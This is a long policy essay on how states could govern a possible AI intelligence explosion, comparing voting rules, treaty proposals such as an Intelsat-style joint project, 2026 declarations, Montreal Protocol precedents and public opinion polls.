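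The Assembly has already voted on whether to stop a line of research. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning, creating a baby who is a genetic copy of someone else. Hardly any government defended the practice, so a treaty looked easy to agree on.

The talks failed over whether the treaty should also ban the cloning of human embryos for medical research. The United States, Costa Rica and dozens of other countries wanted it to, while Belgium, Britain and others wanted to leave that choice to each country. In November 2003 the Assembly's legal committee voted 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to postpone the matter. A year later, delegates gave up on a treaty and turned to a non-binding declaration.

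On 8 March 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on Human Cloning by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity". Supporters could read this as a ban on all human cloning, and opponents could reply that cloning for medical research was compatible with human dignity. Britain and China voted against the declaration and continued to allow such research.

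The winning side had 71% of the votes cast, more than two-thirds, but only 44% of the Assembly's 191 members at the time. The countries that wanted to do the research were mostly on the losing side, so the vote changed little. A vote for an AI pause would have the same weakness if the United States or China opposed it. It wouldn't stop a training run, but it could help campaigners and give cautious governments something to cite.

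The cloning talks also suggest that negotiating everything together is risky. States agreed about reproductive cloning but never got a treaty on it because one side insisted on settling the harder question too. MacAskill's convention would cover about ten subjects. If delegates had to accept or reject them together, a dispute over an intelligence explosion could block a ban on AI-designed pathogens that everybody wanted. Amodei's narrow agreements would avoid this but leave the hardest question for last.

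### Two declarations in 2026

Governments that want more control over AI have begun to organise without the frontier states. On 21 September 2026 Norway and Finland launched a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks companies for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

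This proposal is close to the trigger in MacAskill's plan, and it comes from heads of government. But the signatories ask states only to "explore" the idea and don't say what states would do once they met. Even if an institution had the power to convene states, the United States and China could attend and do nothing.

Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed at the launch. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore. By the next day, 21 countries and the Commission had signed, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The original 20 countries have about 6% of the world's population, and none is a permanent member of the Security Council.

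The second declaration came from a meeting that President Macron of France hosted in Paris on 9 November. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, a public store of test results, and faster warnings about serious incidents. Developers also promise to build ways to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. These would be useful in a pause, but the companies would still decide when to use them.

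The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also adds verification to the urgent priorities, which already included transparency, incident reporting and risk management.

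Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call, but Google and Meta did not. Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but neither the United States nor China signed. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak. It contains no shared limit on risk, so nobody could show that a developer had broken the agreement by building a particular model.

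Five countries signed both texts: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. They could form the core of an open coalition. The Netherlands would give it some power, because the Dutch company ASML makes machines that advanced chip factories can't currently replace.

A coalition could also restrict access to its markets. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, responded to the September call by asking every country to license AI systems, hold executives criminally liable for serious harm, and halt recursive self-improvement. He would shut out companies that can't meet basic safety requirements (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). Governments could do much of this without American permission. Losing a few markets probably wouldn't stop a company that expected to have superintelligence within a year, but it might matter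 to one that needed revenue to pay for its next data centre.

### The G20 and the Manchester Compact

The G20 includes both frontier states, India and most other large economies, and its members have around two-thirds of the world's people. Britain holds the presidency in 2027. On 30 November Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called on nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI. His office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) outlines a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

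Britain had been preparing for this since at least September, when Burnham told business leaders at the UN that he wanted "a single set of global principles and standards". Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported after the Paris meeting that Britain planned to take international AI standards to the G20. On 12 November, Britain and Norway agreed in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) to work more closely on AI, including its international governance.

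The G20 has no treaty or voting rule. Leaders negotiate a statement until nobody objects, so a single country can weaken it. The G20 got around a lone objector in Hamburg in 2017. The leaders' statement recorded that the United States was withdrawing from the Paris climate agreement, and the other members called that agreement irreversible. If the same happened in 2027, the Manchester Compact would in effect become another coalition without the United States.

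A vague compact might well get American support, because almost everyone, including the companies automating their own research, says that people should control AI. A compact that defined control precisely enough to rule out some kinds of research would be far more useful but far harder to agree on. Getting both frontier states to accept a common definition of an AI incident and outside checks on what companies report would be a good result for Britain. Those could later provide the evidence for a trigger.

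### A council, a laboratory and four levels of risk

Cass-Beggs and colleagues designed their framework convention, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, so that states could agree on general aims quickly and settle difficult subjects in separate protocols. A state could sign the convention without signing every protocol. The first protocol would deal with AI that might cause a global catastrophe, and would sort AI systems into four levels.

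| Level of risk | What the protocol would allow |
| --- | --- |
| Negligible | Each country makes its own rules |
| Manageable | Developers and users need a licence that meets global standards |
| Tolerable | Only an international joint laboratory may build and run the system |
| Unacceptable | Nobody may build it until better safety methods reduce the risk |

An intelligence explosion would presumably fall into one of the last two levels. A council of governments would decide where each level begins and what to do about violations. A scientific commission would estimate how risky each kind of system is, an agency would set standards and check compliance, and an adjudicator would settle disputes.

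Suppose the council forbids any system with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year. For comparison, regulators typically require a nuclear reactor's yearly chance of severe core damage to be below 1 in 10,000. The commission finds that reasonable estimates for a new system range from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 200. Cass-Beggs and colleagues want regulators to rely on the most cautious reasonable estimates when scientists disagree. If the council did this, it would use the 1 in 200 estimate and forbid the system.

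This gives developers a reason to improve the science of measuring risk, since narrowing the range could win them permission. But it also gives great influence to the most pessimistic expert the commission considers reasonable. Companies would try to exclude that expert and campaigners to add another.

The design separates the scientific question of how dangerous a system is from the political question of how much danger people should accept, which should make it easier to see what a disagreement is about. The political question still needs a vote. Cass-Beggs and colleagues want a "legitimate and globally representative process", but many voting rules could fit that description. They would let a core group adopt the protocol first, but think it must eventually apply to everyone.

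### How Intelsat shared power

The most detailed voting plan for AI borrows from Intelsat, an organisation that ran communications satellites. The United States led Intelsat's creation in 1964, with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains how the members divided power and why the United States agreed to share it.

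Members paid for the system and voted according to how much they used it, as estimated from international telephone traffic. The count included long-distance domestic calls to places like Hawaii, which raised the American share to 60.1%. New members could never have more than 17% of the votes between them, and the agreement guaranteed the United States at least 50.5%, which let it block any decision.

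But the United States couldn't decide everything alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision required its votes plus another 12.5%, so it needed the support of at least one European country. If members were still deadlocked after 60 days on a budget, contract or launch, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, which was exactly what Canada, Japan and Australia had between them. Europe could therefore delay such a decision for 60 days but not prevent it, and the United States still needed some allies. In practice members made most decisions unanimously.

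The United States kept the UN out of the negotiations because it feared that the Soviet Union would stall them and that developing countries would insist on one vote per country. Negotiating with a small group worked, and the members signed an interim agreement two years after Congress authorised the project.

The United States got a quick deal on its own terms by promising to negotiate a permanent one later. Those talks began in 1969, and the new agreement took effect in 1973. It capped the American share at 40%, no matter how much the country used the system, and created an assembly in which each member state had one vote. By 1979, about fifteen years after the first deal, the American company that had managed the satellites had handed management over to Intelsat, leaving the United States as the largest shareholder.

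The United States accepted this partly because everyone expected its technical lead to shrink. It also needed other countries to build ground stations, or to let American companies build them, because satellites were useless without stations to receive their signals. AI may be different, because a country that launched an intelligence explosion could see its lead grow. Forethought acknowledges that the United States might then be less willing to trade away later influence.

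American allies are stronger in one respect than they were in 1964. The United States could build satellites without them, but its AI companies depend on chips from Taiwan and chip-making machines from the Netherlands. Those allies can use this dependence to bargain until the United States can make its own chips and machines or has stockpiled enough chips.

### MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, January 2026) sets out a draft treaty based on this history. Member states would stop training frontier models for AI research outside a single joint project, which would hire one or more companies to build AGI and eventually superintelligence. The project's board would therefore decide whether an intelligence explosion went ahead, and how fast.

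The project would have nine founding members. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence with each other. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would also be founders because they are essential to making chips. Taiwan is essential too, but MacAskill leaves it out to make Chinese membership more likely. He assumes the United States would refuse to accept China as a founder, but China could join later.

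| Who holds the shares | Portion | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 52% | Invests in proportion |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Invest in proportion |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | Half divided equally, half by population |
| Later buyers | 23% | Countries and companies may buy, but only countries can vote |

Countries would be in good standing if they didn't attack members or train large models without permission. Those in good standing would get access to some of the project's AI and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. Other countries would lose all AI-related trade.

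Votes would be proportional to shares, so the United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, including what values the AI should have, when to deploy a model, and when to release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). The United States and the other founders would together have 67% of the votes, just over the two-thirds needed. If even one sizeable founder objected, the United States would need votes from non-founders.

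The details could undo this apparent limit on American power. If companies bought the whole 23% on offer, only 77% of the shares would carry votes, because companies can't vote. The United States would hold 52 of those 77, or 67.5%. If the two-thirds rule applied to voting shares, the United States would meet it alone. The only remaining check would be the founders' agreement, which the draft treaty at the end of MacAskill's note doesn't include. Negotiators could fix this by requiring two-thirds of all shares and writing the founders' agreement into the treaty.

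A more serious gap is that the draft's list of major decisions doesn't include starting a larger training run or letting AI take over AI research. Members would have to agree by a two-thirds majority on a policy for increasing the models' abilities safely, which might cover these steps. If it didn't, the United States could launch the intelligence explosion alone with its 52% of the votes.

MacAskill also proposes physical checks. Half the project's computers would be outside the United States, the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, so that nobody could use the model unless six founders agreed. These checks might protect the other countries better than votes would, because they would still work if the United States stopped obeying the rules. But if each founder could use the kill switches alone, one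 founder could shut down a beneficial project by mistake, which is the reverse of the unilateralist's curse. If nine founders each had a 10% chance of making this mistake, the chance that at least one would make it is 61%.

Under the plan, the nine founders would hold 67% of the shares, though they have only about 9% of the world's people. India has 18% of the people and would get roughly 1% of the shares without paying. A board seat requires more than 1% of the investment, so India would probably have to pay for one. MacAskill admits that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most people, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get meaningful international control.

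Like the first Intelsat agreement, the treaty would be temporary. Members would negotiate a permanent one within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. The United States gave up votes in Intelsat in the 1970s, while it still needed its partners. But five years after AGI, an intelligence explosion could be over, and the promise to renegotiate might be worth little. Other countries would be safer if the talks had to finish before the project handed its research over to AI.

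MacAskill prefers this to a UN-led project, which he thinks would be less feasible and more likely to stall in the Security Council. He concedes that a UN-led project would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, and that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict. The lower chance of including China is a very serious drawback for an international decision on an intelligence explosion.

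### Nine per cent of the world

Countries differ enormously in population, which weakens the democratic case for one vote per country over votes by investment. Tuvalu, with fewer than 10,000 people, has the same vote in the General Assembly as India, with nearly 1.5 billion.

Two-thirds of the UN's 193 members is 129. On the UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* figures for 2025, the 129 least populous members, from Tuvalu up to Chile, have about 720 million people. That is just under 9% of the world's 8.2 billion. Those states could in principle pass a resolution by a two-thirds vote against the wishes of governments representing the other 91%, and the 65 least populous, with less than 1% of the world's people, could block one.

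Such an alliance is very unlikely. The 129 include Israel, Cuba, Singapore and Haiti, and being small doesn't make them vote together. But the possibility matters for legitimacy, because if the General Assembly voted by two-thirds to pause AI, an opponent could fairly ask how many people the majority represented.

Weighting votes by population instead creates the opposite problem. Seven countries (India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil) have more than half the world's population, so together they could win any majority vote. India and China have 35%, so the two of them could block any decision that needed two-thirds of the votes. Each government would cast all of its country's votes the same way, including those of citizens who disagreed.

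### One division of states, counted five ways

Suppose every UN member votes on a one-year pause in frontier AI research. Of the sixteen members with more than 100 million people, China supports the pause and the other fifteen, including the United States, India, Russia and Japan, oppose it. All the smaller states support it.

The pause then has the support of 178 states, which have about 52% of the members' combined population. For votes weighted by investment, the example uses MacAskill's shares, which give the United States 52%. A double majority requires both enough states and enough people, as in the European Union, where most laws need the support of 55% of member states with 65% of the population.

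| How votes count | For the pause | Against | If over half is enough | If two-thirds is needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One state, one vote | 178 states (92%) | 15 states (8%) | Passes | Passes |
| By population | 52% | 48% | Passes | Fails |
| By investment | Under 48% | Over 52% | Fails | Fails |
| Double majority | 92% of states, 52% of people | 8% of states, 48% of people | Passes | Fails |
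| Veto for the five permanent members | China, France, Britain | United States, Russia | Fails | Fails |

The same opinions produce a landslide under one rule and a defeat under another. Some rules are also more sensitive to small changes. If Iran and Turkey switched sides, the states backing the pause would no longer represent a majority of people, but their number would fall only from 178 to 176.

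Suppose the chair instead asks for permission to proceed, and no state changes its opinion. The fifteen states that opposed the pause vote yes. They lose if each state has one vote, lose narrowly if votes are weighted by population, and win if votes are weighted by investment and more than half is enough. With a veto, China, France or Britain could each block permission, just as the United States or Russia could block the pause. Neither proposal would then pass, and the default would apply.

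States should therefore choose a voting rule and a default together, and they needn't use the same rule for every decision. States can undo a short pause, so ordering one might take only over half of the states with over half of the people. Permission for AI to take over AI research could require two-thirds of both. In the example, the pause would pass and permission would fail.

The United States wouldn't join a body that could outvote it without getting something in return. One possible trade is to give the United States and China a veto over permission to proceed, but not over a short pause. Each would give up the freedom to carry on when most of the world wanted to stop. In exchange, each could prevent the other from launching an intelligence explosion, which neither can do today without threatening or attacking the other.

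## How countries without frontier AI could have a real say

Even under a fair voting rule, many countries would have a seat but little influence. A delegate who can't judge a developer's safety tests has to rely on someone else's judgement, and the states with frontier AI have little reason to compromise with a country that has nothing they need.

### What a small delegation needs

In April 2026 the G77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, told the organisers of a UN meeting on AI what its members needed to take part. In the *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), Uruguay asked for travel money, a chance for every delegation to speak and more time with the experts, and asked whether there would be interpreters. It also asked the organisers to keep avoiding simultaneous sessions, because many delegations are small.

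These requests would matter even more at a convention like MacAskill's, which would have a month to settle ten subjects. If ten working groups met at once, a country with three delegates would miss at least seven, while a frontier state with 60 could send six people to each. Holding the sessions one after another would solve this but leave little time for each subject. Three-minute speeches from 160 delegations would alone take eight hours.

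Paying for travel is the easiest problem to solve. Sending five people for a month might cost $85,000, assuming $500 per person per day plus flights, so covering 130 countries would cost about $11 million. The UN meeting relied on voluntary donations for this. Compulsory dues would be safer, because a voluntary donor can stop paying when it dislikes how a delegation votes.

Expertise is much harder to provide at short notice. Even a government with excellent engineers could have checked little of METR's redacted report on Anthropic. Small states could share a technical office that has the same access as METR but works only for them. The Advisory Centre on WTO Law, which has given developing countries cheap legal help since 2001, is a precedent. An AI office would have to be running before the trigger, because nobody could recruit and vet its staff during a one-month pause.

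### The UN's panel and its dialogue

The UN has set up a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance to involve every country in discussing AI. The resolution that created them, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), limits both to non-military matters. Neither can therefore formally discuss one of the main obstacles to an agreement, the fear that a rival will use AI to gain a decisive military advantage.

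The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity and publish a yearly report on the evidence without prescribing policy. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Secretary-General chose 40, and the General Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The American delegate called the two bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

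The resolution calls for "balanced geographic representation" but sets no regional quotas. It allows at most two members of the same nationality and requires one co-chair to come from a developing country. The members' nationalities, as listed in the United Nations' *Panel Members*, are divided among the UN's regional groups as follows.

| Regional group | UN member states | Panel members |
| --- | --- | --- |
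| Africa | 54 | 8 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 10 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 3 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 4 |
| Western Europe and others, including the United States, Canada, Australia, Israel and Türkiye | 29 | 15 |

The Western group has 15% of the UN's members and 38% of the panel. The imbalance is larger when panel members are counted by where they work. Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *Diversity of Thought and Experience*, found that over half are based in Europe and North America and only three in Africa. The member from Burkina Faso is a professor in Luxembourg, and the one from Senegal teaches at Princeton. People keep their experience when they move, as Kherroubi Garcia points out, but their home governments still can't easily call on them for advice.

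Four other members work for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce. Members must disclose such interests, but Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel's first report left open how the panel secures its independence.

### What the first Dialogue produced

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Over 3,000 people came, including delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, though other counts are higher. El Salvador's co-chair said that many states had been "eager to finally have a say", according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

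The main product was an 18-page summary, which the co-chairs released in September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four points on which the co-chairs saw agreement emerging: AI holds promise for development, countries differ greatly in their capacity to build and govern it, human rights and especially children need protection, and no government or company can govern AI alone. None of the four concerns how fast AI research should go.

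*Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by three legal scholars, found very little in the delegations' statements about a forum that could keep AI development from threatening peace or security. Universal access to the technology was the only recurring theme that the scholars thought might lead to commitments. The consultations beforehand had drawn over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

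A convention on the intelligence explosion would need the votes of many governments that worry more about being left without AI than about AI going too fast. If it offered them only safety, it would leave out what they want most, which is access to AI.

The second Dialogue is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and its co-chairs are supposed to negotiate "common understandings" on priorities. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes how including everyone gives the process its legitimacy but makes agreement on substance harder. The UN hasn't yet decided whether to hold a third meeting.

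### What the frontier states need from others

According to the UN panel's report, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. Other countries share the remaining 10%, but some of them control things that the United States and China both depend on.

| Source of bargaining power | Who has it | How they could use it | Why it might fail |
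| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips and chip-making machines | Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands | Withhold chips, machines or repairs | Existing data centres would keep running |
| Minerals | Congo and Rwanda (tantalum), Chile (copper) | Restrict exports | Buyers can stockpile or find other mines |
| Energy and data-centre sites | The United Arab Emirates, Norway | Inspect, tax or shut down data centres | Companies can build the next one elsewhere |
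| Markets | India, Brazil, the European Union | Refuse to let a company sell its models | A company close to superintelligence may not need the sales |
| Votes | The G77, with over two-thirds of the General Assembly | Condemn a launch or demand a pause | The Assembly can only recommend |

Much of this power shrinks as superintelligence gets closer. If a frontier state holds an 18-month stock of a mineral and expects to have superintelligence in 12 months, an export ban won't slow it down. The same ban could be a serious threat five years earlier. Countries with minerals or sites would therefore do best to bargain together, well before the trigger, since a buyer can usually replace one supplier more easily than several.

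Rivalry between the frontier states also helps other countries, because both states are looking for partners. By June 2026, 24 parties had signed up to Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization, as Tanner and colleagues report. A country that both want as a partner can ask each for more. It would lose much of that advantage if the United States and China made a private deal.

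### Revenue, access and help with testing

In a second *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), which Uruguay delivered at the Dialogue in July, the G77 asked for permanent support for universities, regulators and research centres, along with technology transfer and voluntary financing. Uruguay argued that the next divide would be over "access to the capacity to shape technology". The G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2* reports that delegates made a similar point on the second day, that capacity, not access alone, creates wealth.

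A convention could offer a share of AI revenue. Suppose AI companies earn $1 trillion a year and pay 5% into a fund for the 6.4 billion people outside the United States and China. Each person would get about $8 a year. If an intelligence explosion raised revenue to $20 trillion, each would get about $156, a large sum in the poorest countries. Most of the money would therefore come after a launch, when it would be hardest to hold the companies and their governments to the promise. Other countries would be wise to ask for some of it in advance.

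Guaranteed access to models would have some immediate value. In Geneva, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for locked-in access for developing countries. But a supplier can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, so a guarantee would be more credible if a copy ran in the user's country. A local copy would also be easier to steal or misuse, and developers would probably provide one only for models well behind the frontier.

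Helping these countries test models would cost much less. A country could check how a model performs in its own languages, hospitals and courts, and its testers would learn enough to question developers' claims at a convention. This wouldn't redistribute much wealth, but it would make the country's vote better informed.

### Access for "trusted partners"

In June 2026 President Trump, citing national security, told Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using its advanced models. At their summit in France the following week, G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that might get around the restriction. The partners, which could be countries or companies, would use American models to strengthen their cyber defences against rivals such as China, according to *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, a Reuters report in News Times.

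Countries outside the scheme could be more vulnerable to cyberattacks, as well as missing out on a product. Anthropic's Mythos finds flaws in computer code, which helps attackers as well as defenders. A bank in Nairobi uses much of the same software as a bank in Frankfurt. If only the Frankfurt bank can search its systems with the best model, the Nairobi bank stays exposed for longer, and attackers can study each published fix to find the flaw behind it.

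The scheme could also weaken a convention, because if the United States could add and remove partners as it liked, a government might hesitate to vote for a pause it opposed. Written criteria, a notice period and a right of appeal would reduce this pressure. Giving every country the defensive results, such as fixes for critical software, would also reduce it, even if only some countries could use the model.

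### Selling the world shares in AI

Owning shares in the companies that build AGI would give other countries part of the profits and some control over those companies. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, suggests that companies should build AGI while people and governments around the world buy their shares. He isn't highly confident in the idea and offers it as an option to compare with others.

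In his fullest example, a single American company sells shares to investors in rival as well as allied countries, with a limit of perhaps 20% for any one country. The US government could still regulate the company, and even stop it from developing more advanced models, but would promise not to nationalise it or force foreigners to sell. Some of its data centres would be abroad, where host governments could seize them as a last resort if the United States broke its word.

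Bostrom expects that rivals who owned part of the leading company would have less reason to race it. His plan also relies on existing property law, while an international project would need years of negotiation.

One objection is that shares go to those who can pay. If the company were worth $5 trillion, a 1% stake would cost $50 billion, which is more than the Kenyan government spends in a year but only about 2.5% of Norway's sovereign wealth fund. Bostrom accepts that each person in a poorer country would have very little influence. He replies that they would probably have even less under the realistic alternatives, and that governments or charities could buy shares on their behalf.

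He supports this with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. He puts the coefficient for the world's share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92. If the United States nationalised AI and gave every American an equal stake, the coefficient would be about 0.96, because 96% of the world's people would have no stake.

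That is a fair argument against nationalisation, but it sets a low standard. If everyone in the world received one share, the coefficient would be 0. Bostrom thinks those now in power would be unlikely to accept anything so inclusive. They might accept part of it, though. MacAskill's treaty, for example, would give away a tenth of the shares. In a $5 trillion company, that tenth would be worth about $60 for every person alive.

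Shares may also bring less control than they seem to. Bostrom illustrates his plan with three classes of shares that carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If 1% of the shares were in the top class and the rest in the bottom one, the owners of that 1% would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom says the numbers are only examples and would like both profits and votes to be widely spread, but founders have a reason to keep the shares with the most votes.

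Even if the company's voting shares were widely held, shareholders couldn't settle whether to launch an intelligence explosion, because the host government could still forbid or allow it. A government that had invested its citizens' pensions in the company would also have a financial reason to oppose a pause. People without shares would face the same danger but get none of the returns, so selling shares is a poor substitute for consulting them.

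### How the Montreal Protocol won over poorer countries

The Montreal Protocol phased out CFCs, the gases in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed it in September 1987. China and India, with more than a third of the world's people, did not sign. Both wanted to make refrigerators for their growing populations, and their emissions could eventually have cancelled out everyone else's cuts.

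The Montreal Protocol already let developing countries delay their cuts by ten years if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled substances per person each year. It also penalized countries that stayed out by requiring members to stop importing CFCs from them. But China and India also wanted money. India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, argued that rich countries had done the damage and shouldn't ask India to pay for it.

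In London in 1990, the members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund. It covers the extra costs of complying, such as converting a refrigerator factory to another gas. The first budget was $160 million over three years, with another $80 million available if countries such as China and India joined. That additional $80 million came to about four cents per person in those two countries. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and rich countries have since contributed more than $4 billion.

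The Fund also gave poorer countries real power over the money. Seven developing and seven developed countries sit on its executive committee. If they can't reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority within each group, so neither group can impose its wishes on the other. For example, a proposal backed by all seven developed countries and three developing ones would have ten of the fourteen votes, which is more than two-thirds, but it would fail because most of the developing countries didn't support it.

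In the amended treaty, the parties also acknowledged that developing countries' compliance would depend on the money and technology reaching them. By September 2009 every UN member had joined, and by 2010 developing countries had phased out almost all CFCs.

### Why AI is harder than ozone

Rich countries paid China and India to join the ozone agreement because it couldn't have saved the ozone layer if their two billion people had started using CFCs. A country without frontier AI can't undo a pause in the same way, at least while building frontier models takes enormous numbers of chips, so the frontier states have less reason to pay it to join. This is the biggest weakness in the comparison. It would matter less if training became cheap enough for many countries to build dangerous models, but by then a pause would also be much harder to enforce.

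The grace period wouldn't work well for an intelligence explosion either. A small user could keep using CFCs for ten more years without doing much damage, but one country's intelligence explosion could endanger everyone. A convention could still give poorer countries extra time for lesser duties, such as licensing AI companies or reporting incidents.

Industry also had substitutes for CFCs, so people could keep their refrigerators, but there may be no substitute for the medicines superintelligence might discover. The Fund could calculate the cost of converting a factory, but nobody can calculate what a country loses by waiting for an unknown cure.

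The committee's voting rule is easier to copy. A convention that created a fund from AI revenue could require separate majorities of the countries paying in and the countries receiving money, even if it counted votes on a launch differently.

### Whether a halt would freeze inequality

Money may not satisfy countries that fear a halt would keep them behind permanently. Brazilian and Indian officials made this objection to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five countries keep nuclear weapons and barred all other members from having them. In the early 1970s João Augusto de Araújo Castro, Brazil's ambassador in Washington, condemned what he called the "freezing" of world power. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid" in 1998. Brazil joined the treaty that year, and India never has.

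Similar complaints about AI are already common. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, says in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that AI governance "cannot be decided by a handful of large economies alone". In a joint statement published by the African policy centre CIPESA (2026), civil society groups accuse the AI industry of consolidating "the neocolonial structures of development". If the United States and China stopped now and kept their present models, many people would see the halt as another way for the two countries to lock in their advantage.

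A halt could narrow the gap between countries if it capped every country at today's level of capability. Suppose a country is three years behind the frontier. Under such a halt, it could catch up in three years. Without one, it would stay three years behind even if it matched the leaders' pace, and during an intelligence explosion three years could amount to decades of technological progress. A rule that let only existing frontier states operate at today's level would preserve the gap.

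Countries without frontier AI would need chips to catch up, and most have very few. A pause in frontier training would leave some American and Chinese chips idle, and a convention could require their owners to lend part of that capacity for work on medicine, farming or local languages. Lending computing time would be safer than handing over the chips, because inspectors could watch how borrowers used it.

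## How the public of every country could be consulted

A fair deal between governments could still leave out the people they govern, especially where the government is unelected. States could ask people directly through opinion polls, referendums, citizens' assemblies (groups of people chosen by lot who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations) or large online consultations.

| Tool | Who takes part | What they hear first | Who writes the briefing | How the result reaches governments |
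| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opinion poll | A sample of perhaps 1,000 people per country | Usually only the question | The pollster and whoever pays | Mostly through the press |
| Referendum | Every adult who chooses to vote | Campaign claims, and sometimes an official booklet | The campaigns, plus a government or electoral commission | As a binding or advisory vote under national law |
| Citizens' assembly | Often about 100 people, chosen by lot | Days of evidence from experts | The organisers, usually with a panel of experts | As recommendations, which governments can ignore |
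| Online consultation | Thousands of people, from survey panels or volunteers | A short text and other participants' opinions | The organisers | As a report or a set of data |

### What polls show about superintelligence

In September 2026 the research firm Public First polled people in the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain for Politico. Depending on the country, 45% to 51% wanted to slow AI down to reduce its risks, while 31% to 40% wanted more powerful models for the benefits, according to Vesti.az's *Большинство жителей шести стран увидели в ИИ угрозу человечеству*. Between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. In France the figure was 62.3%, according to Loupia's (2026) *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité*.

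The same fear looks rare when pollsters ask about it differently. When people in nine Western countries were asked to pick the three most likely causes of human extinction, only 9% to 16% included AI, according to YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans*. Both results could be accurate, since someone can think the risk from AI is moderate and still worry more about nuclear war.

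People outside the West seem more positive about AI. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings about AI outweighed negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) notes that worry is high in Western countries. A convention that relied on Politico's six countries would therefore get a misleading picture of world opinion. But people who like AI may still want it to slow down. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (Ipsos, 2026) found excitement and nervousness nearly equal across 32 countries, often in the same people.

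Poll results also depend on the options people are given. In an October 2025 poll, 64% of American adults wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, according to *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. In October 2026 over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, as Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*. But when AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) gave likely voters a choice of approaches, most preferred safety measures to either a ban or no regulation. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Campaigners for a ban and companies opposed to one could therefore each quote polls that support their position.

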